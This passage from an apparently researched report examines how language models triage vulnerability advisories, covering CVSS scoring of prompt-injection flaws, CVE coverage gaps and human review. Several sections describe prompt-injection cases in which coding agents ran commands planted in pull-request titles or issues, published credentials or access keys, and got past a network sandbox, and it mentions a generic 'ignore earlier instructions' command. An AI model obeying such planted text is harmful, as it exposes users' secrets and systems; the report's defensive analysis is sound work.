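The number is low partly because many flaws in AI products belong under other types. OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, gave pages on OpenAI's own sites access to privileged browser functions, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) lists this as improper access control. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, another type may fit better if the product took text from a third party it should not have trusted, or if the problem is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its maker's rules.

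CNAs apply this guidance unevenly. In October 2026, VulnCheck put "Indirect Prompt Injection" in the titles of two records about text planted in web pages or documents, and gave both CWE-1427. VulDB, another CNA, gave a similar flaw in the AI agent DeepSeek-Reasonix both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. A model that names a single weakness type could follow the guidance and still not match the published answer.

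The vendor's own rules also affect which flaws get a record. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns CVEs only to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its servers. This makes some sense, because customers can't patch OpenAI's servers. But a customer whose data leaked through a server-side flaw would still want to know, and wouldn't find out by scanning CVE records.

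These five records show how widely the scores vary. All of them use CVSS 3.1.

| Record | What an attacker could do | Attack Complexity | Loss of confidentiality / integrity / availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-123498 (Vikunja veans) | Make a developer's coding agent change files or run commands | High | Low / Low / None | 3.7 |
| CVE-2026-126767 (OpsTree REMS) | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | Low | Low / None / None | 4.3 |
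| CVE-2024-3303 (GitLab) | Copy the contents of a private issue | High | High / High / None | 6.4 |
| CVE-2026-115415 (Amazon's Strands Agents Tools) | Read passwords and keys on the agent's machine | Low | High / None / None | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-114107 (HKUDS Vibe-Trading) | Run commands with full control of the machine | Low | High / High / High | 8.8 |

Some of these values are hard to infer from the description. The GitLab description mentions only the theft of text, yet the record lists the loss of integrity as High. A model that chose None for integrity would get a score of 4.8 instead of 6.4.

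### Scoring one record

The first flaw in the table is in veans, a tool that connects the project-planning program Vikunja to a coding agent. When a developer starts a session, veans copies project titles and task descriptions into the instructions that the agent treats as authoritative. Anyone with write access to the project can therefore add instructions for the agent, which may then change the developer's code or run commands.

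Some of the metrics are easy to settle. The attacker edits the project over a network, so Attack Vector is Network. The attacker needs an ordinary member's account, so Privileges Required is Low. The developer has to start a session, so User Interaction is Required. A team whose agent starts automatically every night could argue for None, and that change alone would raise the score from 3.7 to 4.2, which is Medium.

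#### An attack that works some of the time

Attack Complexity is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Neither definition gives a success rate. A conventional exploit usually works every time on a vulnerable machine, but a model may follow a planted instruction in one session and not in the next.

VulnCheck rated the attack complexity for veans as High. A good argument for this is that the CVSS specification gives an attack that has to be repeated to win a race condition as an example of High complexity. But repeating this attack takes almost no effort. If the planted title worked in one session out of five, the attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent sessions. Choosing Low would raise the score to 4.6.

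The success rate also depends on which model the developer uses, and the record doesn't list one. A new model could make the attack much harder or easier without any change to veans, and the published score would stay the same.

VulnCheck also scored the Vibe-Trading flaw and rated its complexity Low. Both attacks depend on a model following planted text, and neither record gives a reason for the different ratings. A triage model trained on these two records would have little basis for choosing between High and Low.

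#### Damage that depends on the agent's tools

For veans, VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity Low and the loss of availability None. Those ratings might suit an agent that asks permission before each command. But if the agent can run any command the developer can, an attacker could read, change or delete nearly everything in the developer's account. Rating all three High would raise the score to 7.1.

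The Vibe-Trading record settles this question by specifying that the product passes the model's commands straight to the operating system, with full privileges and no approval step. The veans description doesn't specify the agent's permissions, much as one of the Huntr reports didn't identify which programs would call a flawed library. Models often assume the worst when such details are missing, so they would probably score veans well above 3.7, and it would be hard to call that score a clear error.

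CISA's ratings of a flaw in a Salesforce programming tool show the same uncertainty. GCVE records that the flaw lets an attacker inject code through a prompt. CISA rated the technical impact Total in its SSVC assessment, but in its CVSS vector it rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity Low and the loss of availability None, for a score of 6.5. If total control means High for all three, the score would be 9.8.

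#### Where one system ends and another begins

Scope is Changed if the attack crosses from one security authority into another. In the veans attack, the planted text sits on a Vikunja server and the damage happens on a developer's computer. That resembles stored cross-site scripting, which always counts as Changed.

On the other hand, the flaw is in veans, which runs on the developer's computer along with the agent. If both have the developer's permissions, the attack crosses no boundary after it reaches veans. VulnCheck chose Unchanged, as did the CNAs for the other four records in the table. Changed would raise the veans score to 4.4.

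Each choice except the damage ratings changes the score modestly, but all the choices together make a large difference. With Low complexity, High damage and a changed scope, the score is 9.0. That score may not be right for most users of veans, so a team should record which agent it uses, what the agent can do and whether it asks permission first, and then score the flaw for that setup.

CVSS 4.0 replaces Scope with separate damage ratings for the flawed system and for any other systems affected. A scorer still has to decide where the flawed system ends. VulnCheck rated the damage to other systems as None in its CVSS 4.0 vectors for both veans and Vibe-Trading.

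A broader criticism of CVSS 3.1 is that its metrics vary too little between attacks on language models when people score each attack in isolation. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites earlier work that found this, and proposes scoring the whole route to the attacker's goal instead. An analyst lists what the attacker needs beforehand, such as control of the channel that carries prompts, and then the attack itself. The analyst rates the damage by the final goal, such as leaking patient records.

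The scores in the table range from 3.7 to 8.8, which suggests that CVSS can separate these flaws when the scorer considers the whole product. But much of that spread comes from the damage ratings, which depend on the connected tools, as we would expect from Nagaraja and Bahsi's argument. They demonstrate their method on a model of a healthcare assistant rather than published CVE records, so they don't show that the method would make scorers agree more often.

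### When an advisory quotes the attack

To show that a prompt injection flaw is real, a finder usually has to supply text that triggers it. This made-up advisory has a placeholder where the text would go:

> **Flaw:** The assistant in ExampleDesk follows instructions in ticket titles.
>
> **Affected versions:** All versions before 3.2.
>
> **How to reproduce:** Create a ticket with the title "[ATTACK TEXT]" and ask the assistant to summarise all open tickets. The assistant will e-mail the customer list to the address in the title.
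>
> **Fix:** Install version 3.2.

A real advisory would contain a working instruction to a language model instead of the placeholder, and the triage model would read it. The finder means no harm, and a reviewer may need the text as evidence.

The attack would often fail on the triage model because it was written for another product. For example, an instruction to send a customer list would fail on a model that only summarises advisories, because it has no such list. The risk is greater if the text also contains a general command, such as to ignore earlier instructions, or if the triage system has the same tools as the flawed product. A coding agent that triages flaws in coding agents may have the same tools.

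The late-2026 records shown in full on GCVE's page describe their attacks without quoting any attack text, but the records for OpsTree REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix each include a link to it tagged "exploit". A system that fetches every link for more detail would therefore bring the attack text into the prompt, even though the CNA kept it out of the record.

As a simple precaution, the team's software can check the tags and skip links marked "exploit", or send those pages to a model that has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields. This protection is incomplete because the DeepSeek-Reasonix record also links to a GitHub discussion under a different tag, and anyone in such a discussion could quote the attack.

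A filter that deleted the title from the ExampleDesk advisory would also remove the evidence, and the model might then judge the report incomplete. It would be better to replace suspicious text with a labelled placeholder, as in the example, and keep the original for a human reviewer. The model could still extract the affected versions, the route of attack and the fix.

A cautious model may also make the opposite mistake and treat the advisory as an attack. In Canale's test on security logs, Gemini 4 became more suspicious of cases that contained injected text. That is sensible for a log entry, but a careful finder would normally include such text in an advisory about prompt injection. A model that marked these reports as malicious could cause a team to dismiss real flaws.

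### When the triage tool has the flaw

Claude Code Security Review is a tool from Anthropic that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed code changes. The researcher Aonan Guan put an instruction in the title of one such change. The Next Web reports that Claude ran the commands in the title and included stolen credentials in its findings, which the tool then posted as a public comment. The instruction reached the tool through its normal input, so ordinary use exposed it to the attack.

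Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found similar flaws in agents from Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In the attack on Google's agent, text added to a GitHub issue imitated a section of trusted content, and the agent published its own access key in a comment on the issue.

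In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat conference presented more flaws in coding agents that read GitHub issues and files. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* (2026) describes them:

- **Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316):** Versions before 2.1.163 could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking. An attacker could use those requests to smuggle data out.
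- **Gemini CLI (CVE-2026-12537):** In versions before 0.39.1, a malicious settings file could run commands before the agent's sandbox, which is meant to contain it, had started.
- **OpenAI's Codex:** In a demonstration, the agent's first run copied text from an issue into a file of instructions. Its second run then obeyed the file.

PointGuard AI sells security products for AI agents, but it blames much of the problem on ordinary software. The order in which Gemini CLI loaded its files was a conventional bug, which an update can fix even if the model never learns to ignore planted text. The Codex demonstration is closer to the problems of advisory triage, where some systems have one model take notes on an advisory and another act on those notes. If the second model trusts the notes completely, it can treat an attacker's text as an instruction.

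If a team triages advisories with one of these agents, the agent might read the advisory about its own flaw while it is still vulnerable. It also can't reliably identify the version of the software it runs in unless that software supplies the version number. An ordinary inventory or scanner should therefore match the advisory to the installed version, and an administrator should update the agent before it processes more outside text.

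Installing the update doesn't undo an earlier attack. In its record for Strands Agents Tools, Amazon tells users to install the new version and replace any passwords or keys that the affected tool could have exposed. A team using a triage agent would also need to recheck the ratings the agent gave while it was vulnerable, since an attacker could have changed them without stealing anything.

#### Models judging their own maker's products

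There may also be a conflict of interest when Claude rates a flaw in Claude Code, or GPT rates one in Codex. A model might rate flaws in its own maker's products more leniently, more harshly, or no differently. A team could test this by changing only the product and vendor names in real advisories and checking whether the model's ratings change. The test should use little-known flaws, because a model may recognise a famous one even with the names changed.

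Using a model from a second company is a reasonable precaution, but two matching ratings would be weaker evidence than they appear. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that six models from five companies often made the same mistakes on the same CVEs.

### Flaws that were fixed without a CVE

Guan reported the flaw in Claude Code Security Review to Anthropic in October 2025. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a $100 bounty. It also added a warning to the tool's documentation. GitHub at first called its flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

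Guan told Lyons (2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*) that some users were certainly still "pinned to a vulnerable version". Teams often keep a tool at one version so that updates don't break their systems, and they rely on advisories to learn when they must update. Scanners, KEV and EPSS all identify flaws by CVE number, so even a model that ranks advisories perfectly would miss a flaw that doesn't have one.

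Guan found a way around Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop the agent from contacting unapproved sites. Anthropic says it had already found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. The fix appeared in public code on 27 March 2026 and in version 2.1.88 four days later. The release notes didn't mention the fix, and the flaw had no CVE, so even a team that read every release note would have missed it.

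AI companies sometimes do include such flaws in the CVE list. SecurityWeek notes that an earlier way around the same sandbox was listed as CVE-2025-66479. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) counted 27 CVE records for Anthropic by 12 May 2026, and the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws presented in August both had CVE records. The coverage is uneven, and nobody outside the companies can count the flaws they fixed silently.

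Prompt injection should arguably be treated differently from other flaws. A typical CVE record lists the version that fixes the problem. Stronger prompts and filters often only make an injection less likely to succeed, so a vendor may have no fixed version to list. The risk also depends on what each customer lets the agent do.

But this argument doesn't justify leaving customers uninformed. CNAs already publish CWE-1427 records for smaller products, and a record can describe a partial fix. The argument is weaker still for the sandbox flaw, because the vendor fixed a specific bug in a specific version. Until coverage improves, a team has to keep its own list of the AI agents it runs, with each agent's version and the data it can reach. It should also update the agents regularly without waiting for an advisory.

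### AI companies in the CVE programme

On 14 April 2026, a day before Lyons's report, Lindsey Cerkovnik, head of the CISA branch that manages vulnerability disclosure, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) links the statement mainly to the number of flaws AI tools were finding, rather than flaws in the companies' own products.

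Companies that build language models now find many flaws in other people's software. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 findings reported to maintainers and 733 CVE or GitHub identifiers assigned by 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the company became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July.

The CVE programme has also announced a six-month pilot for AI companies that want to assign identifiers to flaws their models discover. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and a check by a person. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must contact it and can publish its own record after 72 hours if no other CNA has published one. These conditions should make it harder for an AI company to publish an invented flaw of the kind attributed to SQLite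 in July.

The pilot would do much less about missing records for AI agents. Participants can't assign an identifier to a product whose supplier is already a CNA. OpenAI is a CNA, so another AI company that found a flaw in Codex would have to let OpenAI decide whether to assign one. Participants should publish a CVE record for any flaw they disclose publicly, however minor, if it meets the programme's criteria, but this rule doesn't cover flaws that a company fixes without announcing.

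Cerkovnik said in August that the programme may need to add people with AI expertise to its leadership. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that CISA supports writing the programme into law but worries that detailed rules on its boards and members would make such changes harder.

The pilot could also change what triage models read. It suggests that AI companies use their models to assess whether a dangerous setup is likely in practice, which is the fact missing from the veans record. It also recommends having a language model do an SSVC analysis where practical. A hospital's triage model might then read another model's answer in an official record and give the same answer. The two answers wouldn't be independent, especially if both came from the same model, so the record would need to show which judgements a person had checked.

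## What do organisations that use models for triage report?

Organisations that use language models for triage usually say more about what the system does than about how often it is wrong. NIST is building a team of AI agents to help enrich NVD records, and a new US government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle is meant to use AI to sort vulnerability reports. Their official announcements include no accuracy figures. A few companies, including Siemens Healthineers and Elastic, have measured their systems on real work and reported failures as well as successes. Most such figures come from the organisations that built the systems.

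### NIST's enrichment workflow

In April 2026, as it cut back enrichment, NIST told the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that it was exploring ways to automate severity scoring. By August it was developing an AI tool called V-etalon to help enrich records and planned to release it on GitHub, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar*, an August announcement, describes an "AI agent enrichment workflow", which is probably the same project. NIST staff were to present the workflow's architecture on 17 September, along with the problems they had building it and early results from using it at the NVD. The announcement doesn't include those results.

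In an agent workflow, software splits a job into steps and gives each step to a separate model or program. For an NVD record, one agent might collect references, another might choose the weakness type and a third might check their work. When a record is wrong, developers can see which step failed more easily than if one model had written the whole record. Neither announcement describes how NIST divides the work or which steps a person has to approve.

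#### Where a tool could save time

Product lists take up the most enrichment time, so they are the best place to look for time savings. The work is slowest when a product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary of standard names. Some vendors submit their own lists, but even large companies have trouble with the format, so analysts redo them. Outsiders must e-mail requests to change the dictionary, and analysts process each one by hand. NIST is building a console that will let vendors submit dictionary entries in the right format, which should remove some of the retyping without a language model.

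Automated scoring would probably save less, because NIST has already stopped routinely scoring flaws that someone else has scored. The inspector general valued that change at about $800,000 over two years. NIST can't easily drop the rest, because its lawyers argue that the law requires it to score flaws in open-source software. The inspector general disagrees in part, because the law doesn't specify CVSS or require anyone to calculate a score.

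To enrich every record again with its mid-2024 contractor capacity, NIST would need the tool to cut the time spent on each record by about 45%. The inspector general estimated that the contractors could have processed about 5,300 records a month if all of them had been fully trained and had worked on nothing else. VulnCheck's count for 2026 works out at about 9,600 new records a month. If the whole saving came from scoring and product lists, which take up 80% of the time, those two jobs would have to take less than half as long as they do now, including the time people spend checking the tool's answers. This would only stop the backlog from growing.

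#### Checking and labelling the results

A mistake in the NVD spreads further than a mistake in one company's own system. In the 30 days before 7 April 2026, NIST counted about 300,000 unique users, who downloaded an average of 22 terabytes of data a day. If the tool left one affected version off a product list, scanners at many organisations could miss machines running that version.

Users would also need to know which parts of a record came from a model. NIST has had a similar problem before. The NVD couldn't show which organisation had supplied each piece of data until NIST finished updating the system in March 2025. Before then, NIST was unwilling to use CISA's enrichment because users would have taken it for the work of NVD analysts, and the backlog kept growing. A hospital might reasonably trust a version range more if an analyst has checked it than if only a model has read it, but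 it can't tell which is which unless the NVD labels them.

NIST hopes that V-etalon will eventually become "a foundation for the evaluation of vulnerability information". But if NIST also uses the tool to write NVD records, researchers who already test models against the NVD's vectors and weakness types would be comparing one model's answers with another's. Their tests would count any mistake a model shared with V-etalon as a correct answer.

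The planned GitHub release matters because outsiders could test the tool on records they have checked themselves. NIST hasn't always kept users informed about the NVD. Two fields on its public dashboard were inaccurate from at least March to July 2025, and at the end of that year its latest update on the backlog was more than nine months old. The inspector general surveyed people who had signed a 2024 open letter complaining about NIST's silence. Of those who replied, 75% relied on the NVD less than before the backlog, although 80% agreed that it provides data they can't get elsewhere. The respondents had already complained in public, so they may not be typical users.

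Other databases are automating the same work. GCVE (2026), which runs a decentralised system for numbering flaws, called NIST's April cutback a structural change rather than a temporary bottleneck, and promoted its own automatic analysis as more important than before. OpenCVE, a service for tracking CVEs, combines AI extraction of vendor and product names with manual curation and user feedback. It plans to reprocess the entire CVE database, starting with the most recent years, and later add summaries, CPE names and signs of exploitation.

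### Gold Eagle

The NVD deals with published flaws, while Gold Eagle handles reports of flaws that may still be secret and have no fix. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and it opened in mid-July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

Under the order, the clearinghouse should coordinate scanning so that organisations don't search the same software for the same flaws. It should also find flaws and confirm they are real. Finally, it should help decide which fixes matter most and get them to the people who need them. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, can choose whether to take part.

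#### What happens to a report

CISA describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-assisted vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in an existing system called VINCE. In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor work on a fix before publishing. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs both VINCE and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts contact vendors about serious flaws.

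Paul Ruggiero of the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will "use automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports" before delivering them to CERT/CC. If the software ranks a dangerous flaw too low, analysts may see hundreds of other reports first.

Removing duplicates carries a different risk, because two reports about the same function in the same library may describe separate flaws. If the software merges them, CERT/CC might close the case once the vendor has fixed one flaw, leaving the other unfixed. Failing to merge real duplicates is safer but wastes time, since two analysts may contact the same vendor about the same flaw. A useful accuracy figure would count these two mistakes separately.

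The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports, but it gave no numbers. SecurityWeek points out that it also didn't name the participating companies, the AI models in use or the method for ranking flaws. Without the ranking method, a company can't tell whether a low rank reflects the severity of the flaw, the importance of the affected product or a lack of evidence in the report.

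Gold Eagle doesn't replace other channels. CISA wants people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosures, and companies still have to report active attacks through the existing incident channels. CISA also recommends that organisations automate their own prioritisation wherever possible.

#### Why experts doubt it

A month after the launch, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they expected the clearinghouse to have a limited effect. Their most practical concern was staffing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size. Cybersecurity Dive reports that submissions could wait weeks or even months for review, which would remove much of the benefit of using a model to sort them quickly.

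The clearinghouse will also see only a small share of all flaws. Most finders go first to the vendor or the open-source maintainer, and researchers outside the programme will scan whatever they like. Moussouris thinks that coordinating the government's own scanning is a more realistic goal.

Other objections concern how the government has organised the work:

- VINCE would hold details of many unpatched flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments.
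- Moussouris said the Treasury has neither experience of coordinating disclosures nor the long relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built up.
- Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that the government should restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this role.
- IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have all launched coordination projects of their own, and it isn't clear how Gold Eagle will work with them.

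Some of these critics have commercial interests. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, runs one of the competing projects. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerability reports, and the company sells advice on handling them. The concern about staffing doesn't depend on anyone's interests, however, and the government could answer it by publishing CERT/CC's waiting times.

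The experts disagreed about how useful validation would be. Moussouris said that confirming reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would be valuable if the clearinghouse did it well. Lorenc thought the worry about invalid reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Curl's experience partly supports both views. Invented reports had stopped being a problem for its maintainers, but a clearinghouse that checked only whether a bug exists would still send them many bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

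Using Gold Eagle to spread information about fixes had more support. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, and could use that knowledge to tell developers what to fix first. The government could also help operators of old industrial equipment, who often can't install a patch and need another way to reduce the risk. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, so the information needs to spread quickly.

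Companies also have to consider the legal risk of sharing what they find. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats, but as of early September it was due to expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the law would cover what they did through Gold Eagle and, if not, whether a contract could protect them.

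Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of reports processed would be a poor measure, because it rises whenever AI tools submit more reports. The time between a report and the installation of its patch would be more informative, especially if the government could compare similar flaws that did and didn't go through the clearinghouse.

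### Results from working systems

Two companies have published results detailed enough to compare with those of the government projects. The table also includes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, because curl's maintainers judged the reports they received from it.

| System | Task | What the model does unaided | Measured result | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI workflow | Helps enrich NVD records | Not stated in NIST's announcements | None in the announcements | Not stated; a second analyst now checks NVD records |
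| Gold Eagle and VINCE | Validate, merge and rank reports | Would rank reports before CERT/CC receives them | None in the launch statement | CERT/CC handles disclosure |
| Siemens Healthineers' CVE-LLM | Decides whether a flaw affects a product | Drafts the assessment | 86% right on 10,000 assessments after deployment | Experts review, starting with products marked as affected |
| Elastic's bug bounty system | Separates valid reports from invalid ones | Gives a decision on each report | Matched people on 85% of 764 past reports | Elastic compared its answers with earlier human decisions |
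| Anthropic's OSS Scanner at curl | Finds flaws and judges whether they are vulnerabilities | Searches the code and describes each finding | 5 of 45 reported vulnerabilities confirmed | curl's maintainers assessed the findings |

Siemens Healthineers measured answers about its own products, Elastic measured agreement with past decisions, and curl's maintainers applied their own definition of a vulnerability, so the percentages don't show which system is best. Linux distributions also triage advisories, but there are few public accounts of this. One of them, about SUSE's use of Claude on the SQLite records, is second-hand and doesn't include a count.

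These results show some things that a benchmark would miss. At Siemens Healthineers, the model's error rate more than doubled, from about 6% on past cases to 14% on new products and notices. At that rate, it would make roughly 240,000 mistakes if it handled all 1.7 million of the company's monthly assessments. Even a large team of experts would have to choose which answers to check.

Experts who start with the products marked as affected will quickly notice false alarms, but they may take much longer to find a product that the model wrongly cleared. Wrongly rejected bug reports can also take a long time to find, because the person who reported the bug may give up and nobody else has a reason to reopen the case. Elastic discovered that its system was missing real cross-site scripting flaws only when it ran the system on its full history of reports.

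Spot checks help, but small ones can't rule out a serious problem. Suppose a model rejects 10,000 reports in a year and staff recheck 100 of them at random. Even if all 100 rejections were correct, the true share of wrong rejections could be as high as about 3%, or 300 real flaws, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rechecking 1,000 reports without finding a mistake would lower that limit to about 0.3%, or 30 flaws, but would take ten times as much work.

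Real use can also show that a wrong answer was still useful. A benchmark that scored only whether each report described a vulnerability would count most of OSS Scanner's reports to curl as errors, including 36 that described ordinary bugs a project may still want to fix. Whether these bugs make the scanner worth using depends on how long the maintainers spent reading its reports and how many of the bugs they would have found anyway.

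None of the results in the table shows whether people triage better or faster with a model than without one. A company could test this by assigning incoming advisories at random to staff with and without the model's answers, then comparing how long each group took and how many serious flaws it missed.

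## Which decisions should stay with people?

People should make the decisions where a model's mistake would be hard to notice or undo. In triage, these are mainly decisions to close an advisory on the model's judgement, change a system that people depend on, or publish a score that other organisations will reuse. A model can do much of the other work alone, such as collecting evidence, proposing CVSS values and moving an advisory up the queue.

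Human review catches only some mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), security analysts missed 46% of malicious emails that an AI agent had wrongly labeled harmless. Analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the same kind of email.

| Decision | What a model can do alone | When a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an advisory as real | Collect evidence and check that the cited code exists | Before staff reject an advisory, or take an important system offline because of an unconfirmed one |
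| Scoring severity | Propose CVSS values and list the missing facts | When a High or Critical score depends on assumed harm |
| Moving an advisory up the queue | Do it immediately | Later, when staff reach the advisory |
| Closing or downgrading an advisory | Recommend it and give the evidence | Whenever ordinary software can't verify the evidence |
| Applying a fix | Write the fix and try it in a test environment | Before the fix reaches a live system, unless someone approved that kind of update in advance |
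| Publishing a score for others | Draft the record | Before publication |

The table lets a model raise an advisory's priority by itself but not close an advisory on its own judgement, because staff notice false alarms much sooner than advisories closed by mistake.

### Accepting an advisory as real

If a vendor has confirmed a flaw in its own product and released a fix, a team can normally accept the advisory without further checks. An unconfirmed advisory from an unknown finder needs more work, and a model can do the first part. In its notes from a July forum on AI-enabled discovery, the CVE Program (2026) describes MINT, a system researchers are developing for volunteer maintainers. MINT checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, compares the claimed severity with the project's own rules, and writes a summary before the maintainer decides.

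Rejecting an advisory should require evidence that contradicts it, not just a failed attempt to reproduce the flaw. Without such evidence, the advisory should stay open and be marked as unconfirmed. A person should then weigh the risks of waiting against the drawbacks of acting on a flaw that may not exist.

### Scoring severity

The model should choose a value for each CVSS metric, and ordinary code should calculate the score. Feng and colleagues recommend this because it removes arithmetic errors whichever model a team uses. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said at the CVE forum that models may give more useful assessments when they judge each metric against defined criteria than when they produce a number directly.

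The model should also be able to answer "unknown". Suppose an advisory describes a flaw in a library that gives an attacker full control, but doesn't establish whether the attacker needs network or local access, or an ordinary account. If no victim has to act and the damage stays within the flawed component, the code can calculate all four possibilities:

| | No account needed | Ordinary account needed |
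|---|---|---|
| Attack over a network | 9.8 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |
| Attack from the same machine | 8.4 (High) | 7.8 (High) |

An analyst can see from this table which two facts to look for, but might not realise from "9.8" alone that anything is missing. If nobody can find the facts, the team can apply a written policy, such as assuming network access for libraries that process files from the internet.

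Feng and colleagues would send a High or Critical score to a person if the model's reasons depend on a chain of further attacks, a change of scope or missing information. The reviewer should find the missing facts rather than give a second opinion. People often disagree about CVSS scores, and the practitioners who reviewed EAVA's answers corrected only a minority of its mistakes.

This rule doesn't catch flaws that the model rates too low. A team could also have software send a Low or Medium score to a person if the flaw is in KEV or affects a machine that patients depend on. Neither check depends on the model's reading of the advisory.

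### Closing or downgrading an advisory

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict that a log entry is harmless. They also say it must not recommend inaction without explicit evidence that a machine can check. Both rules transfer well to advisories. Software can check a claim such as "The organisation doesn't have this product" against an inventory, but a person should review a judgement such as "An attacker is unlikely to reach this server".

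A closed advisory should also reopen automatically when the facts change, for example when CISA adds the flaw to KEV or an administrator connects the affected machine to the internet. Karthik Swarnam of ArmorCode, an application security company, told TechInformed (2026) that a flaw's operational risk can change substantially even when its technical details don't.

#### A queue of 1,000 advisories

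An invented example shows why closures need more than a spot check. A hospital receives 1,000 advisories, of which 50 are urgent. Its model sorts them as follows:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for staff | 45 | 300 | 345 |
| Closed | 5 | 650 | 655 |

Staff will discover the 300 false alarms as they work through the flagged advisories. To look for wrongly closed ones, they recheck a random 10% of the closed advisories, or about 66. That sample will contain 0.5 missed advisories on average, and there is a 59% chance that it will contain none, in which case the hospital might conclude that the model is making no mistakes.

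Checking the evidence by machine works much better than reading a random sample. Suppose the inventory shows that the hospital doesn't have the affected product in 500 of the 655 cases. If the inventory is accurate, all five missed advisories are among the other 155. At ten minutes each, staff would need about 26 hours to read those, and they would see all five. The random sample would take 11 hours and include an average of 0.5 missed advisories.

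Inventories are often incomplete, so the hospital should still sample some of the 500. Together, 10% samples from ten similar queues would contain five missed advisories on average, enough for a rough estimate of the model's error rate.

### Do analysts catch wrong machine advice?

These calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a wrongly closed advisory will recognise the mistake. Bono's experiment tested this with emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. In it, 167 professional analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails and earned more for fast and accurate work.

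One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each analyst's queue, "not malicious" for a malicious email and "malicious" for a harmless one. Their explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails. Bono told the analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

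| | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails missed when the verdict was wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless emails reported as malicious when the verdict was wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious emails identified when the verdict was right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless emails identified when the verdict was right | 86% | 65% |

The agent's false alarms made no significant difference, so analysts weren't accepting every "malicious" verdict. They were much more willing to accept its verdict that an email was harmless. The equivalent mistake in advisory triage is agreeing with a model that has wrongly closed an advisory.

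Bono draws a different conclusion from the same result. He suggests that analysts shouldn't review emails with a "not malicious" verdict, since they usually agree with it anyway. That saves a lot of time, but a team that never checks closed items can't find out how many were closed by mistake. Bono knew which verdicts were false because experts had already examined every email.

#### Hiding the verdict

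Reviewers could instead decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors, cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Applying Bono's percentages to the hospital's sample of 66 closed advisories gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks.

| Average result for 66 closed advisories | Verdict visible | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
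| Missed advisories in the sample | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed advisories that the reviewer catches | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Correctly closed advisories that the reviewer reopens | 9 | 23 |

Reviewers catch about 50% more mistakes when the verdict is hidden, but they also do more unnecessary work. A sensible compromise would be to show them the model's evidence after they have made a first decision, and let them change that decision. This should prevent some of the needless reopening, though Bono didn't test it. The percentages for advisories could be quite different from those for emails.

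#### What else affects reliance

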